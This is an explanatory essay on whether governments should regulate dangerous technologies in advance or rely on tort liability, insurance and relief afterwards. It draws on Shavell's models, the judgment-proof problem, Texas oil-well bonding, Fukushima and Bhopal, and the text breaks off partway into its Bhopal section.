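# Preventing technological catastrophe or paying for it afterwards: the limits of tort liability and disaster relief

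## What it means to act before or after a disaster

A government can act before a dangerous technology causes harm, by licensing its use, setting safety standards or sending inspectors. Or it can leave the damage to lawsuits, insurance and public aid afterwards. Lawyers and economists call the first approach ex ante and the second ex post, and they have argued for decades over how much each can do.

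In April 1947 ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City, Texas, and injured thousands. Before the disaster, safety rules could have governed how workers bagged, labelled and stored the fertiliser, and how close to homes a ship could load it. Afterwards the victims could sue, claim on any insurance they had, or ask for public money. Lawyers brought 273 suits against the United States government on behalf of some 8,000 injured people, but the courts dismissed them because the statute that lets people sue the federal government preserves part of the government's earlier immunity. Congress then passed a relief act that limited payments to $25,000 per claim. Payments began eight years after the explosion and totalled $17 million, while estimates of the damage ranged from $60 million to "billions". In his 1986 article *Preliminary Reflections on the Law's Reaction to Disasters*,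 the federal judge Jack Weinstein asked why Congress had promised compensation for peacetime accidents with nuclear-powered government ships but not for every disaster that the government causes.

### The terms

Texas City was a technological disaster, one whose main cause is a human-made system or activity. Such disasters are an extreme case of an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and that its operator does not bear. Tort liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, is the usual way of making the operator bear that cost, and private lawsuits enforce it. Its two main forms are strict liability, under which an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and negligence, under which it pays only if it took less than reasonable care.

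In *Liability for Accidents*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2008) uses a simple model to show why either strict liability or negligence can make people careful. An injurer spends x on care, and an accident, which does harm h, has a probability p(x) that falls as x rises. The best level of care for society, x*, minimizes the total of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer pays h after every accident, so its expected cost equals this total and it chooses x*. Under negligence, the court sets the required care at x*. The injurer owes nothing if it spends that amount but risks having to pay h if it spends less, so it again chooses x*.

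Under negligence, a careful operator owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it will run more plants or make more trips than it would under strict liability, where it bears their cost. Shavell notes that this excess matters more when the expected harm remaining after due care is larger, which makes negligence particularly weak for hazardous technologies. Courts apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

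Tort law has two aims, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. The first is compensation, which means giving back to victims what injurers took from them. The second is deterrence, which means that the prospect of paying should make people take care. Weinstein begins from compensation and describes the goal as prompt and full payment by those who caused the harm, at the lowest overall cost. Shavell thinks compensation cannot be the main justification, because ordinary insurance provides it far more cheaply. If people could not be deterred, in his view, it would be best to drop liability and buy insurance. He cites estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Weinstein reported an estimate that considerably less than 40 percent of what defendants spent in asbestos litigation would go to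 the injured.

Disaster relief is public or charitable aid that does not depend on anyone's legal fault. It can compensate victims quickly, but it imposes no cost on whoever caused the disaster. Insurance spreads a loss over many people who pay premiums. It can create moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. It also comes under strain when losses are correlated, meaning that they tend to hit many insured parties at once.

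The line between acting before a disaster and acting after it is also not sharp. Daniel Farber's *Legal Scholarship, the Disaster Cycle, and the Fukushima Accident* (2013) describes a cycle that runs from reducing risk to the disaster and the emergency response, then to compensation through insurance, tort law and public aid, and then to rebuilding, which may or may not include protection against the next disaster. What people expect at one stage changes what they do at another. Planners who count on a successful evacuation, for example, will play down the risk to life when they decide what to build. Liability works in a similar way, since compensation is paid after the harm, but the threat of having to pay it is supposed to encourage precautions beforehand.

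### The argument in premises

The case for acting beforehand rests on these premises:

1. Remedies after a disaster work only if victims can find someone responsible, sue them and make them pay.
2. They work only if money can make good the loss.
3. They prevent harm only if the prospect of paying changes what people do beforehand.
4. Some technologies can cause harm so widespread, severe or irreparable that at least one of these conditions fails.
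5. Governments can reduce the risk of such harm beforehand at a cost worth paying.
6. People cause these disasters, and a government has a stronger duty to stop people from endangering others than to protect them from nature.

The conclusion is that governments should act before such harm occurs and not rely on payment afterwards. This depends on the premise that prevention works. Showing that lawsuits fail is not enough, because a regulator may fail too. Some people add the premise that humans cause the harm, to make the duty stronger, but the conclusion follows at least roughly without it.

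The harms in the fourth premise undermine liability in different ways. When harm is widespread, victims usually have trouble bringing a claim, because they may live in several countries or fall ill decades after exposure, with no way to show whose product was to blame. When harm is severe, the damages can exceed everything the injurer owns. The injurer is then judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages that a court could award. This leaves victims without full compensation and also weakens deterrence, since a company cannot lose more than it has.

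Irreparable harm, such as death or extinction, is harm that no later payment or repair can undo. Liability can still deter such harm, even though it cannot compensate the victims. A company that knows a court can order it to pay for a death may well be more careful. This deterrent disappears only when the harm is also too large for anyone to pay for, or leaves nobody to sue.

Human causation raises a different question, about who owes what to whom, and the facts are rarely clear-cut. In March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami about 45 feet high over the 18-foot seawall of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, knocking out the emergency generators. Officials and industry representatives said that such a wave had been unimaginable. Farber points out that records described a huge tsunami in the year 869, that geological evidence indicated a return about every thousand years, and that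 preliminary modelling in 2008 by experts at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, suggested a much greater hazard than the company's earlier estimate. The tsunami was natural, but the damage also depended on the site and the wall height that people had chosen. Farber calls it almost a cliché in his field that no disaster is truly natural. If he is right, human causation comes in degrees, which makes it hard to draw the line needed to argue that governments have a weaker duty for natural disasters than for human ones.

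### Shavell's four determinants

According to standard law-and-economics arguments, as the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer summarise them, a benevolent government would seldom need to regulate if courts enforced contracts and decided tort claims. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they will be sued for it, and what each system costs to run.

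Liability usually has the advantage when a company knows its own machinery better than a regulator does. The threat of damages leaves the company free to choose the precautions that make sense there, whereas a regulator who misjudges the risk will write a rule that is too strict or too lax. Shavell thinks regulation may do better where nobody would notice a harm, or learn its cause, unless the state made an effort to find out. Fukushima fits the usual pattern in one respect, since the company did the 2008 modelling itself, while the government's safety guidelines did not cover tsunamis until 2006. But knowing more did not lead the company to act in time, and a company's better knowledge helps only if it has a strong enough reason to use it.

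Regulation has an advantage over liability when injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may escape being sued. The threat of damages is weak for a company with few assets, whereas a safety standard applies to it as much as to a rich one. An inspector can also order a company to fix a leaking tank without waiting for a victim who can trace an illness to it.

Liability for negligence costs less to enforce than regulation. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates this with a restaurant sprinkler system that costs $2,000 and cuts the long-term risk of a fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. A fire would do $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers reduce expected harm by $3,000 and are worth installing. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500. A regulator who checks every restaurant spends $500 on each, while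 a court checks only after a fire. The threat of a $100,000 judgment leads restaurants to install sprinklers, so the risk of a fire is 1 percent and the expected cost of a court's checking is $5 per restaurant. Random inspections would lower the regulator's costs, but Shavell shows that the negligence rule would still cost less to enforce.

The example explicitly assumes that courts and regulators make no mistakes and that every restaurant can pay for the fire it causes. Without the second assumption, the result can fail. A restaurant with only $30,000 to lose faces an expected judgment of $1,200, which is less than the price of the sprinklers. The saving on inspections also matters less as the potential damage grows. If a plant's failure could cost billions, even a small reduction in the risk may be worth far more than the inspectors' salaries.

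So two determinants usually favour liability and two favour regulation, and the balance depends on the activity. Shavell concluded in 1984 that societies had, broadly speaking, divided the work sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly constraining activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. This conclusion defends the general pattern but leaves open whether any particular regulator does its job well. A disaster's great size makes it less likely that the injurer can pay, and its wide spread often makes it less likely that victims can sue, but neither gives the regulator better knowledge of the technology.

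### An old concern

Lawyers were worrying about this long before the current debates. A 1963 Columbia University study called Texas City a "discouraging example." Weinstein took up the same example in an article published soon after the December 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which he says killed over 2,000 people and injured about 200,000. He wrote as a judge who had presided over the mass litigation about Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam.

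Weinstein argued that technological disasters are bound to happen and that they were becoming more severe and more frequent. Population growth, crowded cities, new chemicals and trade in technology all added to the danger. Compensation for many disasters was "delayed, expensive and erratic". He thought that courts could handle small and medium-sized disasters, such as airplane crashes, with modest changes to the law. For massive ones, such as the harm from asbestos, he favored national health and disability insurance for everyone or, failing that, a special national court for disasters.

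Although most of his article concerns how to pay victims better, Weinstein wrote that government regulation must be the "first and main line of defense". He thought the prospect of huge damages could give large, responsible manufacturers a strong reason to take care, but doubted that it would do much to deter thinly capitalised operators, who might cause a disproportionate share of disasters. Liability could also drive makers of useful products out of the market. In 1984 one of the two remaining American makers of whooping cough vaccine left because it would not pay sharply higher premiums for liability insurance. Weinstein also did not expect regulators to catch everything, since agencies often lack money and nobody can fully foresee the effects of a new technology. These were a judge's observations, and he did not measure how much either system deters, so they show that the concern is old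 but are weaker evidence that it is correct.

The concern has returned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers fear that these models could cause more harm than any company could pay for. Lawyers and legislators disagree over whether to license and test them beforehand or rely on the courts.

### Insufficient is not useless

Tort liability cannot deal with technological disasters on its own, but it can still help. Weinstein himself thought that the tort system had handled some major airplane crashes relatively well, where the cause was clear and lawyers could combine the claims. Shavell's economic analysis, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), considers a case in which both liability and regulation are faulty, because the regulator lacks knowledge about the risk and injurers may escape suit or be unable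 to pay. Neither instrument alone then reduces risk by the right amount, and either could be the better of the two, but using both is generally better than choosing one.

Scholars disagree about how to combine regulation and liability. Shavell argues that a company that has obeyed the regulations should still be open to a negligence suit, because regulators cannot afford to examine as many aspects of its conduct as a court can after an accident. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes let compliance block the suit entirely, because the risk of litigation may discourage innovations that are worth more to society than to the companies that develop them. In those cases, a safety standard can both limit the danger and give a company that meets it enough certainty to go ahead.

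## Liability when the injurer cannot pay

If a firm worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage, a court can order it to pay the full sum, but the victims will collect at most $1 billion. The firm's managers can anticipate this when they decide how much to spend on safety. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines how this changes what firms do. In its examples, a fire could cost more than the owner of a nightclub or hotel is worth, and spoiled food, harmful drugs, oil spills or radioactive releases could use up everything that even a large enterprise owns.

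### Why care falls with assets

As in the basic model of liability, a strictly liable firm that can pay for all the harm it causes chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)H, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and H is the harm. Each extra dollar of care lowers that probability by less than the one before. The firm therefore spends until one more dollar of care would cut its expected damages payments by one dollar, that is, until −p′(x)H = 1. This level of care is also best for society.

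If the firm's assets, A, are smaller than the harm, H, it loses only A in an accident. It therefore minimises x + p(x)A and stops spending on care where −p′(x)A = 1. At the level of care that is best for society, the last dollar spent prevents a dollar of expected harm but saves the firm only A/H of a dollar, or ten cents if its assets are a tenth of the harm, so the firm spends less. How much less depends on how care reduces the probability of an accident. If that probability is k/x, for some constant k, the firm spends √(kA), and a firm whose assets are a tenth of the harm spends about a third of what is best for society. Shavell shows that a firm with few enough assets may spend nothing on care.

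Many safety measures are expensive items that a firm either buys or does without. Suppose that an accident at a plant would cause $10 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly probability of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, twice its cost. But under strict liability, a firm with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only $10 million a year in expected liability. The precaution pays for itself only if the firm has at least $5 billion in assets, because 1 percent of $5 billion is $50 million.

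Under negligence, the firm needs only $2.5 billion in assets to have an incentive to take the precaution, assuming a court would find it negligent otherwise. Without the precaution, the firm has a 2 percent chance of losing everything, but if it takes the precaution, it owes nothing even if an accident happens. The precaution therefore saves the firm 2 percent of its assets in expectation. Under strict liability it saves only 1 percent, because a careful firm still has to pay for the accidents that remain.

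| Firm's assets | Yearly saving from the precaution, strict liability | Takes it? | Yearly saving from the precaution, negligence | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | No | $20 million | No |
| $3 billion | $30 million | No | $60 million | Yes |
| $5 billion | $50 million | Just | $100 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $100 million | Yes | $200 million | Yes |

This advantage of negligence depends on the court knowing which precaution the firm should have taken and whether the firm took it. Negligence also doesn't require a careful firm to compensate the people it harms. With $3 billion in assets, the firm in the example takes the precaution under negligence, so it owes nothing to the victims of any accident that still happens. Under strict liability, the same firm skips the precaution and accidents are twice as likely, but the victims can share the $3 billion.

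A firm with few assets may also run a plant that costs society more than it brings in. With the precaution, the plant costs society $150 million a year ($50 million for the precaution and $100 million in expected harm), so it is worth running only if it brings in more than that. The firm with $1 billion skips the precaution and expects to lose $20 million a year to lawsuits. It will therefore run a plant that earns $30 million a year while doing $200 million of expected harm. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power plant that could cause billions in losses.

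Some economists doubted that poor firms take too little care. Shavell's model treats care as effort, which leaves the firm's assets intact. T. R. Beard objected in 1990 that a firm often pays for care with money it would lose anyway if an accident bankrupted it. Care then costs the firm less than it costs society, so the firm might take enough care or even too much. But for rare disasters the effect is very small. In the example, the firm would have lost the $50 million anyway only in the 1 percent of years in which an accident happens despite the precaution. The precaution effectively costs it $49.5 million, and the assets it needs under strict liability fall from $5 billion to $4.95 billion.

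van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reject Beard's reasoning more directly, at least for firms that raise all their money from shareholders. A firm that acts for its shareholders would not leave spare cash where accident victims could take it. It would pay the cash out as dividends, so every dollar spent on safety is still a dollar less for the shareholders. If they are right, A is partly something that the firm chooses.

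### Staying small on purpose

Companies can arrange their business so that the party liable for an accident cannot pay for it, and oil shipping shows several ways of avoiding liability. In 1990, it became clear that a new American law, the Oil Pollution Act, would in effect remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would curtail shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid owning oil until it reached their plants, and one Texas trader offered to own it during the voyage, and so carry the liability risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned one ship. According to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite, such companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5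 percent in 1991. Much of that rise may have come before the 1990 law, so the law cannot explain all of it, but the announcements by Shell and Elf leave little doubt that those two companies were trying to avoid liability.

These moves undermine tougher liability as a response to the judgment-proof problem. In the running example, a company with $10 billion and ten plants takes the precaution at each of them. If it puts each plant into a separate company with $1 billion, none of the ten companies will take the precaution, even if a court doubles the damages. Tougher liability also gives small firms a cost advantage over large ones, since a small firm can leave most of the damages unpaid. Van ’t Veld and colleagues identify a condition on economies of scale in accident prevention under which imposing liability is sure to make society better off. Where the condition fails, they think liability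 may be a "high-stakes gamble", because it may leave a dangerous industry to firms that cannot pay.

In 1990, the economists Ringleb and Wiggins looked across American industry for signs that companies were moving hazardous work into firms too small to be worth suing. They argued that the number of small firms in dangerous industries grew during the 1970s, as courts began enforcing liability more aggressively for slow-acting hazards such as carcinogens at work. A 2002 study by Alberini and Austin found that toxic accidents were less likely in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms. Both results fit the model, but Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, points out that such studies compare different industries, places or sizes of firm, which may differ in other ways too. Neither study therefore isolates the effect of being unable to pay.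 Dangerous industries, for example, might have gained small firms in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

### When parent companies escape the bill

A better test would change how much a company stands to lose and nothing else about it. The United States Supreme Court came close to providing one in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case under CERCLA, the federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites. Regional appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution, and the Supreme Court sided with those that protected parent companies more. Parent companies in some regions therefore gained protection that those elsewhere already had.

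Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this split to compare how subsidiaries' pollution changed in the two groups of regions. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to those in the other regions. Subsidiaries in weaker financial condition drove the increase, as the judgment-proof model would predict, because their bills would otherwise have reached the parent. The companies invested less in reducing pollution. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a commentary on the research, reports that production-related pollution abatement fell by 15 to 17 percent. Akey and Appel found no evidence that plants produced more or that companies moved production between plants.

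This is good evidence that companies respond to what they can lose. But a rise of 5 to 9 percent is modest, and it concerns emissions that happen every year. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for the same comparison. Companies could have a stronger incentive to neglect a rare disaster, because the harm would exceed their assets by more, or a weaker one, because a disaster would also destroy a valuable plant and its managers' careers.

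The figure is much larger in later research on chemical companies. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, adding one layer to a corporate hierarchy came with a 39 percent increase in the degree of toxic emissions. I would give this figure less weight if it is only an association, because a company that plans to do dirtier work has a reason to add the layer first.

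### Bonds for Texas oil producers

The clearest evidence comes from a state that required its smallest oil and gas producers to post bonds. Wells can pollute groundwater if nobody plugs them at the end of their life, and a producer that goes bankrupt leaves the plugging to the state. A bond is meant to cover such costs. The producer either deposits assets with the regulator and gets them back once it has finished safely, or buys a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a set amount if the producer fails without cleaning up. Insurers charge more to firms with weak finances or poor safety records, so a firm pays for at least some of its risk while it is still in business.

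Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, and in 2001 it passed a law requiring them from all producers. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, often years earlier, so firms could not choose to be among the last to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare firms that already had to hold a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one. Most of the producers were very small, and four-fifths had revenue of less than about $1.05 million a year.

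The requirement immediately pushed about 6 percent of producers out of the market, beyond those who would have left anyway. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that 28.3 percent of the smallest fifth of firms left in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate rose only from 7.0 to 7.1 percent. The smaller four-fifths of firms produced about 5 percent less, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

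Pollution fell as well. Firms leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month, and after the change they abandoned about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's research summary *Risky business* (2019) reports that they fell among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. The number of blowouts (uncontrolled eruptions from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent.

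The figure for blowouts is the least reliable of these. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular companies, so he used totals for the whole state, and the estimated fall shrinks to 51 percent when he compares the state with neighbouring Louisiana. The fall in abandoned wells is more convincing, because it was sharp, concentrated among small firms and directly tied to the cost that the bond covered. But it does not show how much of the improvement came from firms taking more care and how much from careless firms leaving. The difference may not matter much to the public, but it matters to anyone who hopes a bond will make a given operator safer.

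A company can still shed a liability by selling the asset that carries it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed sales of oil and gas wells in the United States and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be sold to low-revenue firms. After the sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells that were not sold, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. In Texas the bond requirement had moved production towards larger and cleaner firms, so which firms buy such wells may depend on whether buyers have to put up money first.

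### Fukushima

Nuclear power can cause larger losses than Texas oil. Under a 1961 statute, the operator of a Japanese nuclear plant is strictly liable for nuclear damage, with no upper limit, whereas many other countries cap the amount. This is about as strong as legal liability can get, but the law required the Tokyo Electric Power Company to hold financial security of only ¥120 billion for the Fukushima Daiichi site. Compensation after the 2011 accident passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times as much.

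The company could pay such sums only because the state provided the money. In 2011 Japan set up a public body that passes government funds to the company to meet claims. The company and other nuclear operators repay the money over many years. In 2012 the public body put ¥1 trillion of new capital into the company and took majority control. Victims therefore received far more than they could have recovered from a bankrupt company. But the shareholders kept a stake in a firm that might otherwise have collapsed, and operators that had no part in the accident helped to pay for it.

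Faure's *In the aftermath of the disaster* (2016) argues that liability can encourage companies to reduce the risk of disasters, but that government-financed compensation is less likely to do so. After an accident like Fukushima, a government can hardly refuse to help tens of thousands of evacuees, and an operator that expects a rescue has less reason to fear unlimited liability. Nobody knows whether Tokyo Electric's managers thought this way before 2011. They may have believed that a huge tsunami would not come, in which case the threat of larger damages would have made little difference.

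Shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf for failing to prevent the accident, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about ¥13.3 trillion. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. Even if the first judgment had stood, the four could have paid only a tiny fraction of it. Putting managers' personal wealth at risk may well make them more careful, but it adds almost nothing to what victims of a large disaster can collect.

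### Requiring assets, bonds or a solvent parent

If firms have too little to lose, a government can bar them from operating until they have more assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the required assets should be less than the harm a firm could cause, which is $10 billion in the running example. A firm with $9.9 billion takes the precaution and bears 99 percent of the expected harm, so it behaves almost exactly as it should. Keeping it out would prevent almost no harm and would forgo the value of its plant.

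Under strict liability, any firm that meets a $5 billion capital requirement would still take the precaution. But a firm with exactly $5 billion would bear only $50 million of the remaining $100 million of expected harm, so it might run a plant whose costs slightly exceed its benefits once all the expected harm is counted. A higher requirement would prevent some of these plants but also exclude some worthwhile ones, and the government has to weigh the two effects. The requirement can be higher if firms can easily raise more capital, because it will then exclude fewer worthwhile plants.

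Any asset requirement disadvantages firms that are safe but small, because it selects firms by wealth regardless of their conduct. In his 1986 article, Shavell imagined a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but had expected losses of only about $100,000, because accidents were unlikely. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the right to run the plant should be able to run it. If the law requires assets of $2 million, a firm with less cannot, even if it would have taken fairly good care.

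A bond requirement can be much easier for such a firm to meet than an asset requirement, because the firm has to pay only the premium. Suppose the firm with $1 billion has a plant that earns $200 million a year. If an insurer can see that the firm has taken the precaution, a fair premium for a $10 billion bond is $100 million. After paying the premium and $50 million for the precaution, the firm still makes $50 million. It is worth having in business, but a $5 billion asset requirement would have shut it out.

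The result changes if the insurer cannot see what the firm does. A fully insured firm gains nothing from the precaution, so it will skip it, and the insurer will expect this and charge $200 million. The premium still discourages plants that are not worth their risk, but it no longer encourages precautions. A safe small firm also pays as much as a careless one unless it can prove that it is different. Shavell finds that requiring insurance is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but that either may be better when they cannot. The Texas insurers could check a driller's record, but an insurer of a new technology may have no record to check. It is also far from certain that anyone would sell a $10 billion bond.

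In practice, governments often set bonds too low to test these limits. Boomhower notes that the bonds required of American oil and gas producers are often very small relative to the potential damage, and he suggests that other states would benefit from raising theirs to at least the Texas level. Bonding rules are also easy to reverse. Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle* reports that the Trump administration withdrew a 2024 federal rule in 2025.

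Making parent companies liable puts the wealth of the whole group at stake. A parent can often see how its subsidiary behaves and can insist on precautions, as a well-informed insurer would. The rise in emissions after *Bestfoods* suggests that the threat of parent liability had reduced them. The case is weaker when a parent cannot see what its subsidiary does, and a company that expects to become liable may reduce its own capital. Parent liability also does not cover a company that sells its riskiest assets to an unrelated buyer. Holding former owners liable too gives sellers some reason to care who the buyer is. After the oil companies Fieldwood and Cox went bankrupt, earlier owners had to pay for closing down the wells, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

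These remedies work best for harms that somebody could pay for. BP was rich enough to pay for its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but few operators could pay for one like it. If a harm would cost $1 trillion, requiring operators to hold assets close to that amount would effectively ban the activity, and no parent company or previous owner would have enough to cover the shortfall.

Asset requirements and bonds also combine liability with regulation, because the government has to set the amount and check that each firm has met it before the firm starts work. To set the amount well, it has to estimate how much harm an accident could do and how far care would reduce the risk. In Shavell's model the state knows both, though it cannot see how careful each injurer is or how much each one gains from the activity. A government that knew that much about a new technology could often write a decent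 safety rule as well. The rule would make a poor firm take the precaution, which the threat of a lawsuit cannot do. But a firm that obeyed the rule would still pay little or nothing towards the remaining $100 million of expected harm, and so would have too much reason to build the plant.

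## Liability when victims cannot bring or win a claim

A company that can afford to pay for any disaster it causes may still expect to pay for few of them, because its victims cannot sue or cannot prove their case. In the running example, a precaution costing $50 million a year halves the 2 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. Suppose the company has ample assets but a court would hold it liable after only 30 percent of its accidents. The precaution prevents $100 million in expected harm each year but saves the company only $30 million, so the company does not take it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the chance of being held liable were at least 50 percent.

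### How companies escape

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, call such a company a disappearing defendant. Sometimes nobody can find out who caused the harm, or an illness appears only after the legal deadline for suing has passed. In one Alabama case that Weinstein cites, the deadline was counted from the victim's last exposure to radiation in 1957, although the symptoms of cancer appeared only in 1975. Even people with a good case may not sue if the cost and delay would outweigh the award. A leak that costs 100,000 households $300 each does $30 million of harm, but no household will spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer to recover $300.

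Other victims sue and lose because they cannot prove what made them ill. Suppose a company's chemical raises the number of cancers in a city from 100 to 150. The chemical caused a third of the 150 cases, but doctors usually cannot tell which. Many common-law courts require a victim to show a probability of more than 50 percent that the defendant caused the illness. Each patient can show only a one-in-three probability, so all 150 lose. If the chemical had raised the number to 250, each patient could show 60 percent, and the company would have to pay for every case, including the 100 it did not cause.

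The same rule can protect a company when several make the same product. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, gives the example of a manufacturer with 40 percent of the market. If victims cannot tell whose product they used, there is only a 40 percent chance that this manufacturer harmed any one of them. Because no victim can show that it was more likely than not responsible, it always escapes liability and has no reason to take care.

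Immunity also protects governments from some lawsuits. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, residents sued the Army Corps of Engineers for failing to provide adequate flood protection. Rabin notes in *Some Thoughts on Compensation and Remedial Relief for Disasters* that a federal appeals court dismissed their claims in 2012 under the statute that had defeated the Texas City suits, because that statute exempts discretionary decisions by officials.

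When a defendant is foreign, it may be unclear which country's courts will hear the case and whose law they will apply. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American AI model. Users harmed by the chatbot's advice may be able to sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would owe them anything.

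### Which disasters courts handle well

Weinstein sorted disasters by how hard it is to connect a victim's injury to its cause. The hardest group includes DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that harmed some of their daughters many years later. Many companies made it, and the daughters often could not find out which one had supplied their mothers.

| Kind of disaster | Examples | Main obstacle for victims | How courts coped |
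|---|---|---|---|
| One event with a clear cause | Air crashes, factory gas leaks | Deciding who pays, and under which law | Fairly well for major air crashes |
| One product with a clear effect, victims in many places | Thalidomide, which caused birth defects | Differing laws, and limits on combining cases | Not wholly successfully |
| A common illness that a product may have caused | Cancers near nuclear tests | Showing that the victim would otherwise have stayed well | Some victims won and others lost |
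| A common illness and many possible producers | DES, hazardous waste | Showing also whose product it was | Badly, unless special laws helped |

Courts handle air crash claims relatively well because the victims, the place and the airline are known within hours. Lawyers combine the suits, use findings from one trial in the next, and agree informally on much of the rest. But lawsuits over a single event can still be slow. After a fire killed 164 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, the injury suits took over eight years to settle.

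Weinstein also classified disasters by how many legal systems they involve. Even a gas tank explosion on Staten Island, seemingly a purely local matter, led to suits in a federal court and several New York state courts. In a case over nuclear testing, a federal judge in Utah awarded damages in 1984 to some of the people who blamed their cancers on fallout, but an appeals court threw out the awards in 1987 because the government was immune.

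### A smaller share or a lower ceiling

A company that courts hold liable 30 percent of the time expects to pay 30 percent of whatever harm it does, while a company that cannot pay for all the harm pays at most what its assets are worth. In the running example, the precaution would save $30 million for either a rich company with a 30 percent chance of being held liable or a company with $3 billion that is certain to be held liable.

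Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this match is a special case, which holds when a precaution makes accidents less likely but not smaller, and when paying for it does not reduce the assets that victims could claim. A containment wall that costs $10 million a year, for example, might not prevent accidents but cut the harm from $10 billion to $4 billion. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent, the wall prevents $60 million of expected harm a year. The rich company saves 30 percent of that, or $18 million, so it builds the wall. The company with $3 billion saves nothing, because it would lose everything in an accident with or without the wall.

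Their model also weakens the case for negligence over strict liability. That case usually assumes that a careless company pays for every accident, including those that care would not have prevented, but in practice the company can often avoid paying by showing that an accident would have happened anyway. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a stadium owner who builds a nine-foot fence when the proper height is ten feet. The owner is liable for balls that clear the fence at a height between nine and ten feet, but not for higher ones.

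In the running example, half of the careless company's accidents would have happened even with the precaution. If the company had to pay for all of its accidents whenever a court held it liable, the precaution would save it $60 million a year, and the company would take it. If it had to pay only for the accidents its carelessness caused, the saving would fall to $30 million, the same as under strict liability. The negligence rule's advantage over strict liability therefore depends partly on whether courts can tell which accidents care would have prevented.

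### Multiplying the damages

When companies sometimes escape liability for harm they cause, the standard remedy is to raise the damages in the cases that succeed. If a company is held liable 30 percent of the time, a court can divide the damages by 0.3. In the example, it would order the company to pay about $33.3 billion for $10 billion of harm. The precaution would then save the company 30 percent of 1 percent of $33.3 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected harm it prevents.

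This fully restores the incentive only if the company can pay the $33.3 billion. A company with $10 billion can pay for all the harm it does, but it cannot lose more than it has, so the multiplier adds nothing and the precaution still saves it only $30 million. The company needs about $16.7 billion before it will spend $50 million on this precaution. Multiplied damages may therefore work well against a large company that evades many modest claims, but they do little about disasters that could use up everything a company owns even without the multiplier.

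To set the right multiplier, a court also has to know the 30 percent figure, but it sees only the cases that reach it. If it guesses 10 percent, it will multiply damages by ten and may drive worthwhile plants out of business. Even with the right multiplier, victims who succeed receive more than three times their losses, and the rest still receive nothing.

### Bhopal

The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 was a single event with an obvious source, but the company with the money was abroad. Union Carbide, of New York, owned 50.9 percent of the Indian firm that ran the plant. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the Indian government owned another 22 percent. A device for neutralising escaping gas had been off for three weeks, and a flare system had been out of service for three months.

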